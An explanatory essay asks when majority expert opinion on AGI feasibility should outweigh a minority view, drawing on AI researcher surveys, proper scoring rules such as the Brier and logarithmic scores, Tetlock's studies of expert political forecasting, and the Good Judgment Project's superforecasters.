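# When should expert forecasts outweigh minority expert views on AI feasibility?

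## The question, and how the accuracy of a forecast is measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. Most AI researchers who have answered surveys about it doubt that current methods will produce it. A minority, well represented at the companies with the largest systems, expects them to. Current methods here are large neural networks that learn from very large amounts of data using a great deal of computing power. Scaling means improving them by adding data, computing power and model size without changing the basic approach.

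Whether to side with the majority of experts depends partly on facts about AI and partly on how often experts are right about the future of their own field. Meteorologists developed many of the tools for measuring forecast accuracy, because they make forecasts every day and soon learn the outcomes.

### Majority of whom?

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a US-based scientific society, published a survey in which 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. About two-thirds of the 475 participants came from academia, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Participants chose which of the survey's themes to answer questions on. Only 31% answered those on embodied AI (robots and other systems with a physical body), for instance,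 and AAAI (2025) told readers to keep the resulting bias in mind.

Surveys that recruit people through their conference papers have a different gap. The research group AI Impacts has run such surveys since 2016. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that the organisers of the newest round think it probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues used for the invitation list. The minority view is strong at those companies, so a poll of their staff could produce quite different results.

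Senior figures at AI companies also disagree with each other, however, so the split is not simply between companies and universities. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both described AGI as close, while Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that scaling up large language models would not lead to human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is somewhere in between. In January 2026 he thought that AGI might need "one or two more breakthroughs", and he listed what was missing, including learning from a few examples, learning continuously and better long-term memory (Fortune, 2026).

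The choice of answers a survey offers also matters. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers who had published on AI whether AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52.4% said it does, 19.4% said current methods are enough and 26.2% said they might be. With a middle answer available, only a bare majority was sceptical. The sample is small, and AI had advanced considerably since the AAAI survey, so nobody can say how much of the difference between the two surveys comes from the wording.

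### What would count as AGI

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI and related thresholds. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Hassabis's definition is stricter and requires every cognitive capability that people have, up to the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. Cybernews gave its respondents a less strict definition, which required a system to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of those respondents, 22.3% thought that AGI, defined this way, already existed.

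Company leaders differ just as much. In 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described himself as "70 to 80% there", while Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had already arrived. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* gives Huang's working definition as an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. But Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, rejects the idea that AGI is close. Much of this disagreement would disappear if all three used the same definition.

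The wording of a question can change forecasts enormously, even within one survey. In the newest AI Impacts round, researchers gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence (unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people) would arrive by 2042. When asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2098. Portfolio notes that the survey's organisers do not fully understand this 56-year gap.

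Forecasts can also be ambiguous about which moment they refer to. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between the date when a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that built it, the date when people widely use it, and the date when it visibly changes the economy. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

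### Dated probabilities, date estimates and feasibility judgements

People make three kinds of statement about the arrival of AGI. A dated probability is the chance that an event happens by a deadline, such as a 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2035. A date estimate is a single year or a probability distribution over many years. A feasibility judgement is about whether an approach can work at all, usually without a number or a deadline. The AAAI respondents who answered "unlikely" made a feasibility judgement.

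A probability that something will happen by a given date, or an estimate of the date itself, can be scored, but only after the question resolves, meaning that the outcome is known. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) similarly lists different methods for checking weather forecasts that give a single value, a probability or a description in words. For forecasts in words, the methods are visual inspection and sorting into categories, such as rain or no rain.

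It is hard to tell whether a feasibility judgement about AGI was right or wrong. If no AGI exists in 2040, a believer in scaling can say that nobody has scaled far enough yet. If AGI exists in 2030 and grew out of today's language models with some additions, a sceptic can say that the additions were the breakthrough, or that "unlikely" never meant "impossible". To check the judgement, someone first has to restate it as a probability with a date, a definition of AGI and a rule for what counts as a current method.

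Doubt about current methods also does not imply a distant date for AGI. In the Cybernews survey, 22.3% of respondents thought that AGI already existed and 43.7% expected it within five years, for a total of 66%. Yet 52.4% considered a fundamental breakthrough necessary, so at least 18% of the sample must be in both groups. People can consistently expect a breakthrough soon, which is why a reader cannot take "current methods are not enough" as a forecast of when AGI will come.

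### The Brier score

The most common score for dated probabilities comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, set out to find a measure that would not tempt forecasters to write down something other than what they believed for the sake of a better mark. For yes-or-no events, the usual modern form is:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

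Here n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and xᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

If seven of ten events happen, a forecaster who says 90% every time is off by 0.1 on those seven and by 0.9 on the other three. The squared errors are 0.01 and 0.81, so the average is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25. Someone who says 50% every time is off by 0.5 on all ten events and also scores 0.25. The first forecaster favored the correct outcome on seven events but did no better than someone who favored neither outcome. Always saying 70% gives a better score of (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21.

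Brier's original formula adds the squared gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so its scores are double these numbers and range from 0 to 2. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions, and he calculated that a constant forecast of 30% would score 0.42, double the 0.21 it would score if only the gap for rain were counted. Anyone comparing published scores needs to check which version each one uses.

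### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies: of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. The Brier score combines the two:

Brier score = calibration error + spread of the outcomes − discrimination

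The forecaster who always says 90% is 0.2 above the actual rate of 70%, and the square of that gap, 0.04, is the calibration error. The spread of the outcomes is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A forecaster can avoid that part only by telling the events apart, and this one gives every event the same probability, so discrimination is zero. The total is 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25.

Suppose another forecaster gives 90% to five of the events, all of which happen, and 40% to the other five, of which two happen. The two groups happened 100% and 40% of the time. Each figure is 0.3 away from the overall 70%, so discrimination is 0.3² = 0.09. Slight underconfidence about the first five events adds 0.005 to the score, which still falls to 0.125. The last column of the table shows the logarithmic score, a different measure, for the same forecasts.

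| Forecasts for ten events, seven of which happen | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Always 50% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Always 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% for five, 40% for five | 0.005 | 0.09 | 0.125 | 0.39 |

A forecaster can be good at telling likely events from unlikely ones and still state the wrong probabilities. Brier compared 85 forecasts of rain with what followed. Where the stated probability was below 20%, rain came 7% of the time, and where it was 80% or more, rain came 50% of the time. The forecaster could evidently tell wetter occasions from drier ones but set the high probabilities much too high. Brier's remedy was to adjust the scale. Given enough past forecasts, a reader can correct overconfident experts' probabilities in the same way with simple arithmetic, but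 the correction can't make up for an inability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

Good calibration alone is easy to achieve and not very useful, since anyone who assigns every event its long-run average frequency will have it. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) therefore describes the aim of forecasting as maximizing sharpness, which means concentrating probability on few outcomes, while staying calibrated.

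### Why honesty pays under a proper rule

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability q but reports p. Her expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Her report affects only the first term, which is zero when p equals q, so she does best by reporting what she believes. Gneiting and Raftery call a scoring rule strictly proper if the honest report is always the single best one.

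Other scoring rules that look just as sensible can fail this test. If the score is the gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring, a forecaster who believes in a 70% chance would expect a better score from saying 100% (0.30) than from saying 70% (0.42), so she has a reason to exaggerate. Counting how often a forecaster was on the right side of 50% removes that incentive, but it still gives her no reason to report her true probability, because 51% and 99% get the same score. Most informal verdicts on who "got AI right" use this count.

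No scoring rule applies to public statements about AGI, and the speakers often have other things to gain. Fortune observed that company leaders' predictions help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of hardware spending. Sceptics can have a stake too. LeCun, for example, has proposed a different design for AI systems, which Sarma and colleagues describe. Either camp may therefore state more or less confidence than it has, though this doesn't show that anyone is wrong.

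### The logarithmic score

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which Gneiting and Raftery trace back to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. It depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Take the natural logarithm of that probability and drop the minus sign, so that lower is again better. (Gneiting and Raftery kept the sign and treated higher as better; most later work uses the opposite convention, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).)

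This rule is also strictly proper, but it penalizes confident errors far more heavily. If a forecaster says 90% and the event does not happen, the Brier penalty is 0.81 and the logarithmic penalty is 2.30. At 99%, the Brier penalty rises only to 0.98, while the logarithmic penalty doubles to 4.61. At 100%, the Brier penalty reaches its maximum of 1, while the logarithmic penalty is infinite, and no number of later successes can offset it. For the ten events, always saying 90% gives the same Brier score as always saying 50%, but a worse logarithmic score.

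The difference between the logarithmic and Brier scores matters for questions of feasibility. In the Cybernews survey, 3.9% of researchers said that AGI cannot be achieved. If they meant a probability of exactly zero and AGI were achieved, they would receive an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score, but under the Brier score only a slightly larger penalty than if they had said 5%.

### Scoring a date

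Date estimates need a different score, because it matters how far off they were. If a forecaster names one year, the natural score is the number of years by which the forecast missed. If she spreads probability over many years, the continuous ranked probability score applies. It is the sum, over all possible deadlines, of the Brier score for "the event will have happened by then". Gneiting and Raftery note that this score is in the same unit as the outcome, here years, and that it equals the size of the miss when the forecast is a single date. Single-year forecasts can therefore be compared with forecasts that spread probability over many years.

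Suppose AGI arrives in 2040. A forecaster who named 2050 scores 10 years. One who put half of her probability on 2030 and half on 2050 scores 5 years, because she was less committed to any one wrong year.

Surveys often publish only a median date, the year by which respondents see a 50% chance of the event. A 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens by then. The outcome is informative only if the survey also reports more of the distribution, such as the probability the same respondents gave for a date ten years earlier. Forecasts for earlier dates can also be scored sooner.

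### Good compared with what?

A Brier score should be compared with the score of a baseline forecast, a simple rule that somebody could have followed without special insight. A score of 0.05 is much better than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%, but if the questions concern rare events that happen 5% of the time, anyone who answers 5% to all of them will score slightly under 0.05 without knowing anything about the individual events. For weather, the baseline is the historical frequency of rain on that date, while for technology it is more often "no change" or "the trend continues".

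The skill score that Gneiting and Raftery describe is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that only equals the baseline, and less than 0 for one that does worse. In Brier's ten-forecast example, the actual forecasts scored 0.19 on his doubled scale. If the forecaster had relied on a climate record that suggested a 20% chance of rain each time, the score would have been 0.44. The forecasts improved on that baseline by 0.25 out of a possible 0.44, which is a skill score of about 0.57.

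The other useful comparison is with different people who answered the same questions. The questions must match because some things are easier to predict than others. An expert who forecasts next year's result on an established AI test may well score better than one who forecasts a scientific breakthrough ten years out, but their scores wouldn't show which of them has better judgement. The problem is worse when forecasters choose their own questions, as they do in interviews and essays.

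### How many questions it takes

Luck affects a short forecasting record more than skill does. Suppose every event in a series has a 70% chance, independently of the others, and one forecaster always says 70% while a rival always says 90%. After one question, the overconfident rival has the better Brier score 70% of the time, because he scores better whenever the event happens. After ten questions, he is still ahead or level 38% of the time. After a hundred, that chance is below 2%. These two forecasters differ greatly in quality, and it takes even more questions to separate two who are both fairly good.

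The arithmetic also assumes that the events are independent. If fifty questions about AI all depend on whether progress speeds up or slows down, a forecaster who misjudges the pace will get most of them wrong, so fifty such questions provide little more evidence of accuracy than a few would.

We don't yet know whether scaling leads to AGI. Even when we do, the side that was right will have been right about only one question, which is weak evidence of better judgement. A case for trusting either side now has to rely on how similar people did on other questions, but Sarma and colleagues caution that forecasters who are well calibrated on short, precise questions may be badly calibrated on long, vague ones. AI researchers know the subject but mostly lack a forecasting record, while superforecasters, who are chosen for top accuracy in forecasting tournaments, usually lack the subject knowledge.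 According to the RAND review, there is no empirical basis for deciding whether subject knowledge or a forecasting record should count for more when the question is AGI.

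## Tetlock's twenty-year study of political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has measured how much subject knowledge helps people forecast world politics. Over almost twenty years, he collected dated probability forecasts from people who advised or commented on politics for a living, then scored the forecasts against the outcomes. He reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Many people know only an overstated version of his findings, that experts predict no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. His less famous results on confident people with one big idea matter more for judging a minority view.

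### The experts, the questions and the competition

Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, according to his later paper *Forecasting tournaments* (2014). In *About this Issue*, an online essay in Cato Unbound, Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner put the number at about 28,000. Press accounts often give 82,361, nearly three times as many. Most questions had three possible answers and the experts gave a probability for each, so the larger figure probably counts every probability separately.

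The experts were economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, and all took part anonymously. They typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of work in their field, as Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book.

For each question, an expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, so giving an outcome six points meant assigning it a probability of 60%. The outcomes for a question about economic growth might be less than 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, and more than 3.25%. For an election, they might be that the government lost ground, held its position or strengthened it. The main questions were about outcomes one, three or five years ahead, and experts answered some inside their own subject and some outside it, as Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues explain in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion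 variables in world politics* (2024).

Tetlock scored calibration and discrimination, and he compared the experts with several competitors. The "chimp" was a rule that gives each of the three outcomes a probability of one third. Psychology undergraduates at Berkeley formed another group. The "dilettantes" were experts answering questions outside their own subject, so the study's educated non-specialists were also specialists in other fields. He also used simple rules, such as "the recent past continues", and statistical models that predict a quantity from its own earlier values and those of related quantities.

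### How the experts did

On average, the experts did slightly better than random guessing and far better than the undergraduates, who did worse than random guessing. Experts forecasting in their own fields did about as well as those forecasting outside them.

The experts' narrow lead over the chimp may understate their knowledge, because overconfidence worsens their scores. Summed over all three outcomes, the chimp's Brier score is always 0.67, and lower scores are better. An expert who puts 80% on one outcome and 10% on each of the others scores 0.06 when the favored outcome happens and 1.46 when it does not. This expert must favor the right outcome 57% of the time to match the chimp, while random guessing would pick it 33% of the time.

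Experts beat or tied some of the simple rules but lost badly to the statistical models. Tetlock and colleagues recall that experts also had trouble beating forecasts based on past frequencies for changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of the book, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, people overestimated the probability of change from the status quo, and specialists did so more than dilettantes. This probably explains much of the experts' poor performance.

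Tetlock wrote in his book that knowledge of a subject beyond a "stark minimum" produced more overconfidence than accuracy (quoted on the blog Bayesian Investor). His explanation, quoted on the blog Isegoria, is that an expert who knows more facts can find more of them to support a favorite theory.

Famous experts were more overconfident than obscure ones. This may be partly because journalists prefer decisive guests to hesitant ones, so fame didn't necessarily worsen anyone's judgement. Either way, an expert's prominence was no reason to expect accurate forecasts.

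But some people were consistently better than others. LeCompte reports that those who did well on short-term questions also did well on long-term ones and on questions outside their own subject. They differed from the rest in their way of thinking rather than their years of experience.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the first chapter of the book, Tetlock took the labels "hedgehog" and "fox" from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing, work within one tradition and apply its central idea to every new case, while foxes know many little things, draw on several traditions and accept that they sometimes contradict each other. Tetlock used a questionnaire about how the experts reasoned to place each of them on a scale between the two, and he also studied the reasons they gave for their forecasts.

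Foxes did better than hedgehogs on both calibration and discrimination, for short-term and long-term questions, and inside and outside their specialties. Hedgehogs did notably badly on long-term questions in their own specialty. What experts believed mattered less than how they thought, although moderates did better than extremists on every scale Tetlock used, including left to right and optimist to pessimist. Even the most fox-like experts did much worse than the statistical models.

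The two groups differed most in how they reacted to their own mistakes. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability from evidence, gives how much a person's confidence in a theory should change after a forecast succeeds or fails. After a failure, foxes changed their confidence by 59% of that amount and hedgehogs by 19%. After a success, foxes changed theirs by 60% and hedgehogs by 80%.

Suppose an expert is 75% sure of a theory that implies an 80% chance of some event, while a rival theory implies 20%. If the event does not happen, her confidence should fall to 43%. At the average rates, a fox's would fall to 56% and a hedgehog's to 69%. One failure and one success should cancel out, leaving her at 75%. The fox would end up slightly above 70%, but the hedgehog would be about 85% sure. A run of mixed evidence can therefore make hedgehogs on both sides of an argument more certain.

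Foxes were especially prone to overestimating probabilities when a question was split into detailed scenarios. When Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, their probabilities added up to 1, as they should. He then split the question into scenarios with different election results, referendum results and economic conditions, and asked for the probability of each. The total rose to 1.58 on average and to 2.09 among foxes, who imagined each scenario a little too easily. After the foxes adjusted their probabilities to add up to 1 again, their accuracy had fallen to the hedgehogs' level.

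Hedgehogs also did much better as a group than alone. Their average forecast was about as accurate as the foxes' and beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, whereas the foxes' average beat about 70% of individual foxes. Collins explains that the hedgehogs' extreme mistakes balanced each other out. Averaging does this only when the mistakes go in different directions, so it wouldn't remove the error shared by people who all expect scaling to produce AGI, or by people who all rule it out.

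### Bold successes and what they cost

When something surprising happens in politics, a hedgehog has usually predicted it. Gardner and Tetlock called this a plausible defense of hedgehogs in *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011). Hedgehogs make bold forecasts, so they account for a disproportionate share of the spectacular successes, but many of their bold forecasts also fail. Gardner and Tetlock consider it a value judgement whether the successes are worth the false alarms.

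Suppose a hedgehog gives a 90% chance to each of ten dramatic changes, a fox gives 20% to each, and one of the changes happens. The hedgehog can fairly say that he alone predicted it. But his Brier score is 0.73 and the fox's is 0.10, and lower scores are better. Anyone who hears only about the success will wrongly conclude that the hedgehog is the better forecaster.

Tetlock tried several changes to the scoring that might have rescued the hedgehogs, and LeCompte goes through them:

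- He gave extra credit for extreme forecasts that came true. No reasonable amount of credit made up for the extreme forecasts that failed, and when hedgehogs were at their boldest they were wrong more often than right.
- He allowed for the difficulty of the questions. This helped foxes as well, so hedgehogs did not catch up.
- He allowed for disputes about what had actually happened. Foxes and hedgehogs raised such disputes about equally often.
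- He tried to correct for experts who had deliberately leaned towards optimism or pessimism, for instance because they thought it safer to overestimate a threat. The gap remained.
- He gave partial credit for near misses. This helped hedgehogs more, since they had more misses, but only an implausibly large amount of credit closed the gap.

Experts also applied the near-miss argument inconsistently. They often said that an event they had predicted had almost happened, but hardly any of them made the same allowance for a rival whose prediction had failed.

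When judging a confident minority, it helps to see all its bold forecasts, including the forgotten ones, because someone in a large and varied group will have predicted almost any surprise. The minority may still be right, and its members aren't necessarily hedgehogs. A researcher who is certain that language models will lead to AGI may be reasoning from one big idea just as much as one who is certain that they never can.

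The value judgement also doesn't require anyone to accept an inflated probability. A government that would suffer badly from an unexpected event can prepare for it based on the fox's 20% estimate.

### The chimpanzee misreading and Caplan's objection

In an interview with Tetlock for *Wired*, Lehrer wrote that the experts chose the right answer less than 33% of the time and that a dart-throwing chimp would have beaten the vast majority of them. But Tetlock and colleagues write that the study did not show that experts' forecasts were no better than a chimp's, and that reviewers keen to expose false expertise often exaggerated how badly the experts had done. The study also did not show that forecasting more than five years ahead is futile, because it had no data on such forecasts.

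Some people cited Tetlock's book as a reason to ignore experts on the consequences of Brexit. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock called this a "somewhat dangerous misreading", and added that he wasn't saying the experts would be right.

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks even Tetlock's own account is too hard on experts. Writing on Econlib (2005), he pointed to a rule in the book's appendix against asking experts "dumb" questions too often. Caplan argued that experts usually agree on the questions that seem dumb to them, so the rule removed the questions on which they would have done well. On this view, Tetlock showed that experts are overconfident about controversial questions but did not test their settled knowledge.

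Caplan's second point, on Econlib (2007), is that the answer format made random guessing look better than it is. A random guesser who has to choose between three sensible ranges for economic growth can't predict that the economy will grow by a million percent. Caplan also thought Tetlock should have put much more emphasis on the undergraduates, who were the only laypeople in any major comparison and did far worse than the experts.

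Tetlock has since conceded much about the choice of questions. He and his colleagues write that a fair test of expertise needs questions of middling difficulty. Experts will look useless if the questions are like naming the US president 25 years in advance, which nobody can do. They also can't show special skill on questions that are too easy, such as whether Pakistan or Iceland was more likely to build nuclear weapons. The usual solution would be a random sample of all the important questions, but no one knows how to define that set. Tetlock and his colleagues instead propose that people who believe in long-range forecasting and people who doubt it each pick questions that the other side will find hard.

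Caplan is right that the comparison with the chimp is not very informative by itself. The comparison with simple rules is harder to dismiss, because the rules were applied to the same questions with the same three possible answers, and experts still had trouble beating some of the rules. Dilettantes also answered the same questions.

Caplan's defense of experts doesn't much help the majority in the AAAI survey either. It covers only questions that experts have settled, and the future of scaling isn't one of them. He agrees that experts are overconfident about unsettled questions.

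### Forecasts for 25 years

Tetlock also asked a few of the experts to look further ahead, and by 2022 the outcomes were known. He questioned 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 about two things that change slowly. One was whether a given country would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons, backed by a test explosion. The other, asked only in 1997, was whether a country's borders would change, through secession or through force or negotiation between states. Forecasters gave a probability for the next 5, 10 and 25 years.

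Specialists beat non-specialists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. The table gives the average Brier scores from the study by Tetlock and colleagues, with two baselines. The "past frequency" baseline is demanding because it uses the true rate of change over the period, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Subject and horizon | Specialists | Non-specialists | Past frequency | No change |
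|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The nuclear specialists' advantage came mostly from discrimination. For the 25-year period, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that did declare nuclear weapons and 9% to those that did not, while the non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. Over all periods, 23% of the specialists' forecasts above 50% were wrong, compared with 45% for the non-specialists, so the specialists were not simply predicting proliferation more often.

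Discrimination can also be measured by how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a country that went nuclear than to one that did not. Guessing would score 0.5. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to critics of the study, reports that specialists scored 0.97 on 25-year forecasts and non-specialists 0.89. The specialists' lead grew as the horizon lengthened.

These are impressive results from people who spent about a minute on each country, but they are based on very little data. Only four of the forecasters in 1988 and eleven in 1997 were nuclear specialists, and only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed status. Tetlock and colleagues say that they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance, and that the period was a calm one. They also found that the specialists' lead did not come from easy cases such as Sweden and Brazil, since the specialists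 were still ahead when only the three countries that went nuclear counted as hard cases.

The forecasts about nuclear war show how a good record can mislead. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave an average chance of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while the other forecasters gave 13%. No one did, and the specialists scored better. Tetlock and his co-authors calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists' average Brier score over their 10-year and 25-year forecasts would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. Experts who think a disaster less likely than other people do will look like better judges as long as it doesn't happen.

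Forecasts of a breakthrough such as AGI are scored the same way. Each year without AGI improves the scores of those who gave it a low probability for that year, whether or not their reasons were sound. If AGI arrives, the scores of those who gave it the lowest probability will worsen the most.

### From political events to technical feasibility

Specialists did better on nuclear weapons than on borders. One commentary on the study, *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, suggests that this is because nuclear proliferation is a technical subject, on which a well-informed outsider is at a disadvantage. Tetlock and colleagues similarly write that the science needed to build a bomb is much better defined than the political science of what makes borders move.

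The nuclear specialists did not have to judge whether a bomb was possible, because several countries had already built one. One of them explained in 1997 that "many states can build the bomb but powerful forces deter them", then named South Asia and North Korea as the places to worry about. The forecaster combined known engineering with knowledge of governments, their fears and the pressure on them. AI is also a technical subject, and AI researchers know more than outsiders about how current systems work, as the nuclear specialists did about bombs, so the specialists' record seems to favor trusting AI researchers about AI. But they have no working example to draw on, because nobody has yet built an AGI by scaling, and there is no established theory of how much data and computing power it would take, or whether any amount would be enough.

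Tetlock's main study is even further from the question of AI feasibility. Its experts judged elections, economies and wars, which depend on many people's decisions, whereas a physical or mathematical limit on a method does not. Someone who understands the method may see such a limit long before it shows in the results. The average accuracy of political commentators is no reason to dismiss an argument for such a limit without examining it.

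Tetlock's study applies better to the parts of the AGI debate that resemble the questions its experts answered. A researcher who goes from "this method has a known weakness" to "AGI is unlikely before 2040" is making a forecast that also depends on investment, competition, government policy and the inventiveness of other researchers. Specialist knowledge of neural networks covers only some of these factors, and political experts with comparable knowledge of their own subjects were overconfident in their forecasts.

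Tetlock's experts predicted too much change, and simple rules did well partly because most things in politics stayed as they were or followed a slow trend. This finding does not carry over directly to AI, which has improved quickly, so "no change" and "the trend continues" are very different forecasts. A researcher who expects progress to stall is predicting a break from the trend, and one who expects it to end in AGI is extending the trend well beyond anything yet observed.

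## The Good Judgment tournament: why combined forecasts beat most individuals

Tetlock's experts made their forecasts alone, and he only measured their accuracy. From 2011 to 2015, he and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, a much larger study that also tried to improve forecasts. Its top performers became famous as superforecasters, but the project made its official forecasts by combining thousands of people's answers. A survey of AI researchers also combines people's answers, so it matters how much of the project's success came from the forecasters and how much came from the way it combined their answers.

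### The tournament and its questions

In 2011 a report from the US National Academy of Sciences called for systematic tracking of intelligence analysts' forecasts. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, then set up a forecasting tournament. Five university-based teams competed to collect probabilities from many people and combine them as accurately as possible (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*).

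More than 25,000 forecasters made well over a million predictions, according to Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016), in *Superforecasting*. IARPA chose the questions, so no team could pick easy ones. The questions included whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by April 2012 and who would win Taiwan's presidential election. In the first two years, questions stayed open for 2 to 418 days, with an average of 102. IARPA also looked for questions with a reasonable answer between 10% and 90%, according to Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. This largely avoids questions that are too easy or too hard to reveal any skill.

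Good Judgment's volunteers were amateurs but not typical of the public. They needed a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of tests. Almost two-thirds had some postgraduate training, and they did nearly as well as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers. They were paid $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, regardless of their accuracy.

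The Good Judgment Project won the tournament every year. IARPA stopped funding the other university teams after the second year, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler report that the project was 35% to 72% more accurate than the rival teams. Both work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project. In this literature, "35% more accurate" apparently means a 35% lower Brier score.

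### What training, teams and selection added

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments that the project ran inside the tournament. In the first year, the project randomly assigned volunteers to different training and working conditions. Some learned to reason about probabilities, some learned to imagine scenarios, and others had no training. The training took about 45 minutes. Some volunteers worked alone, some worked alone but saw the spread of other people's forecasts, and others discussed the questions in online teams.

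Probability training worked better than scenario training, and both worked better than none. Team members did better than people who only saw others' forecasts, who did better than people who saw none. In the second year, the researchers kept the most effective conditions and added a new one. They called the 60 best forecasters of the first year, about the top 2%, superforecasters and put them in five teams of 12.

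The table gives average Brier scores from the second year, for questions that stayed open at least a month. The tournament used Brier's original 0-to-2 scale. A forecaster who gave every possible answer the same probability would have scored about 0.53 over the two years.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
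| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, training reduced the score of people working alone by about 8%, and teamwork reduced the score of untrained people by 18%. Training and teamwork together reduced it by 28%. Superforecasters scored about a third lower than the trained teams. In their first week on a question, they were about as accurate as untrained people working alone were in the last week, when much more news was available.

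Kokotajlo calculates that a forecaster who always says 80% and is right 80% of the time would score 0.32, while one who always says 93% and is right 93% of the time would score 0.13, close to the best superforecasters' scores.

### Skill, luck and effort

The first year's best forecasters did not, as a group, fall back towards the average in the second year, as they would have if they had mostly been lucky. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, a later paper from the project, reports the same result for two years in a row. Individuals moved up and down, but Kokotajlo reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. By luck alone, about 2% of them would have stayed in the top 2%.

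The 70% probably overstates how much of the lead was personal skill, because superforecasters also got better working conditions. Once selected, they joined teams of other excellent forecasters, and the researchers did not keep a comparison group of equally good people in regular teams. Superforecasters also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question in the second year, compared with 1.6 for members of regular teams.

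Evidence from the other forecasters avoids most of this problem. Mellers and colleagues ranked 743 regular participants after only 25 questions had closed, then followed the 100 best and the 100 worst through the remaining 174. The two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart for the rest of the two years. Across all forecasters, Kokotajlo reports a correlation of 0.65 between accuracy in one year and accuracy in the next. A correlation of 0 would mean that past accuracy doesn't help predict future accuracy, and 1 would mean that the prediction is perfect. Even a fairly short record can therefore separate very good forecasters from very bad ones.

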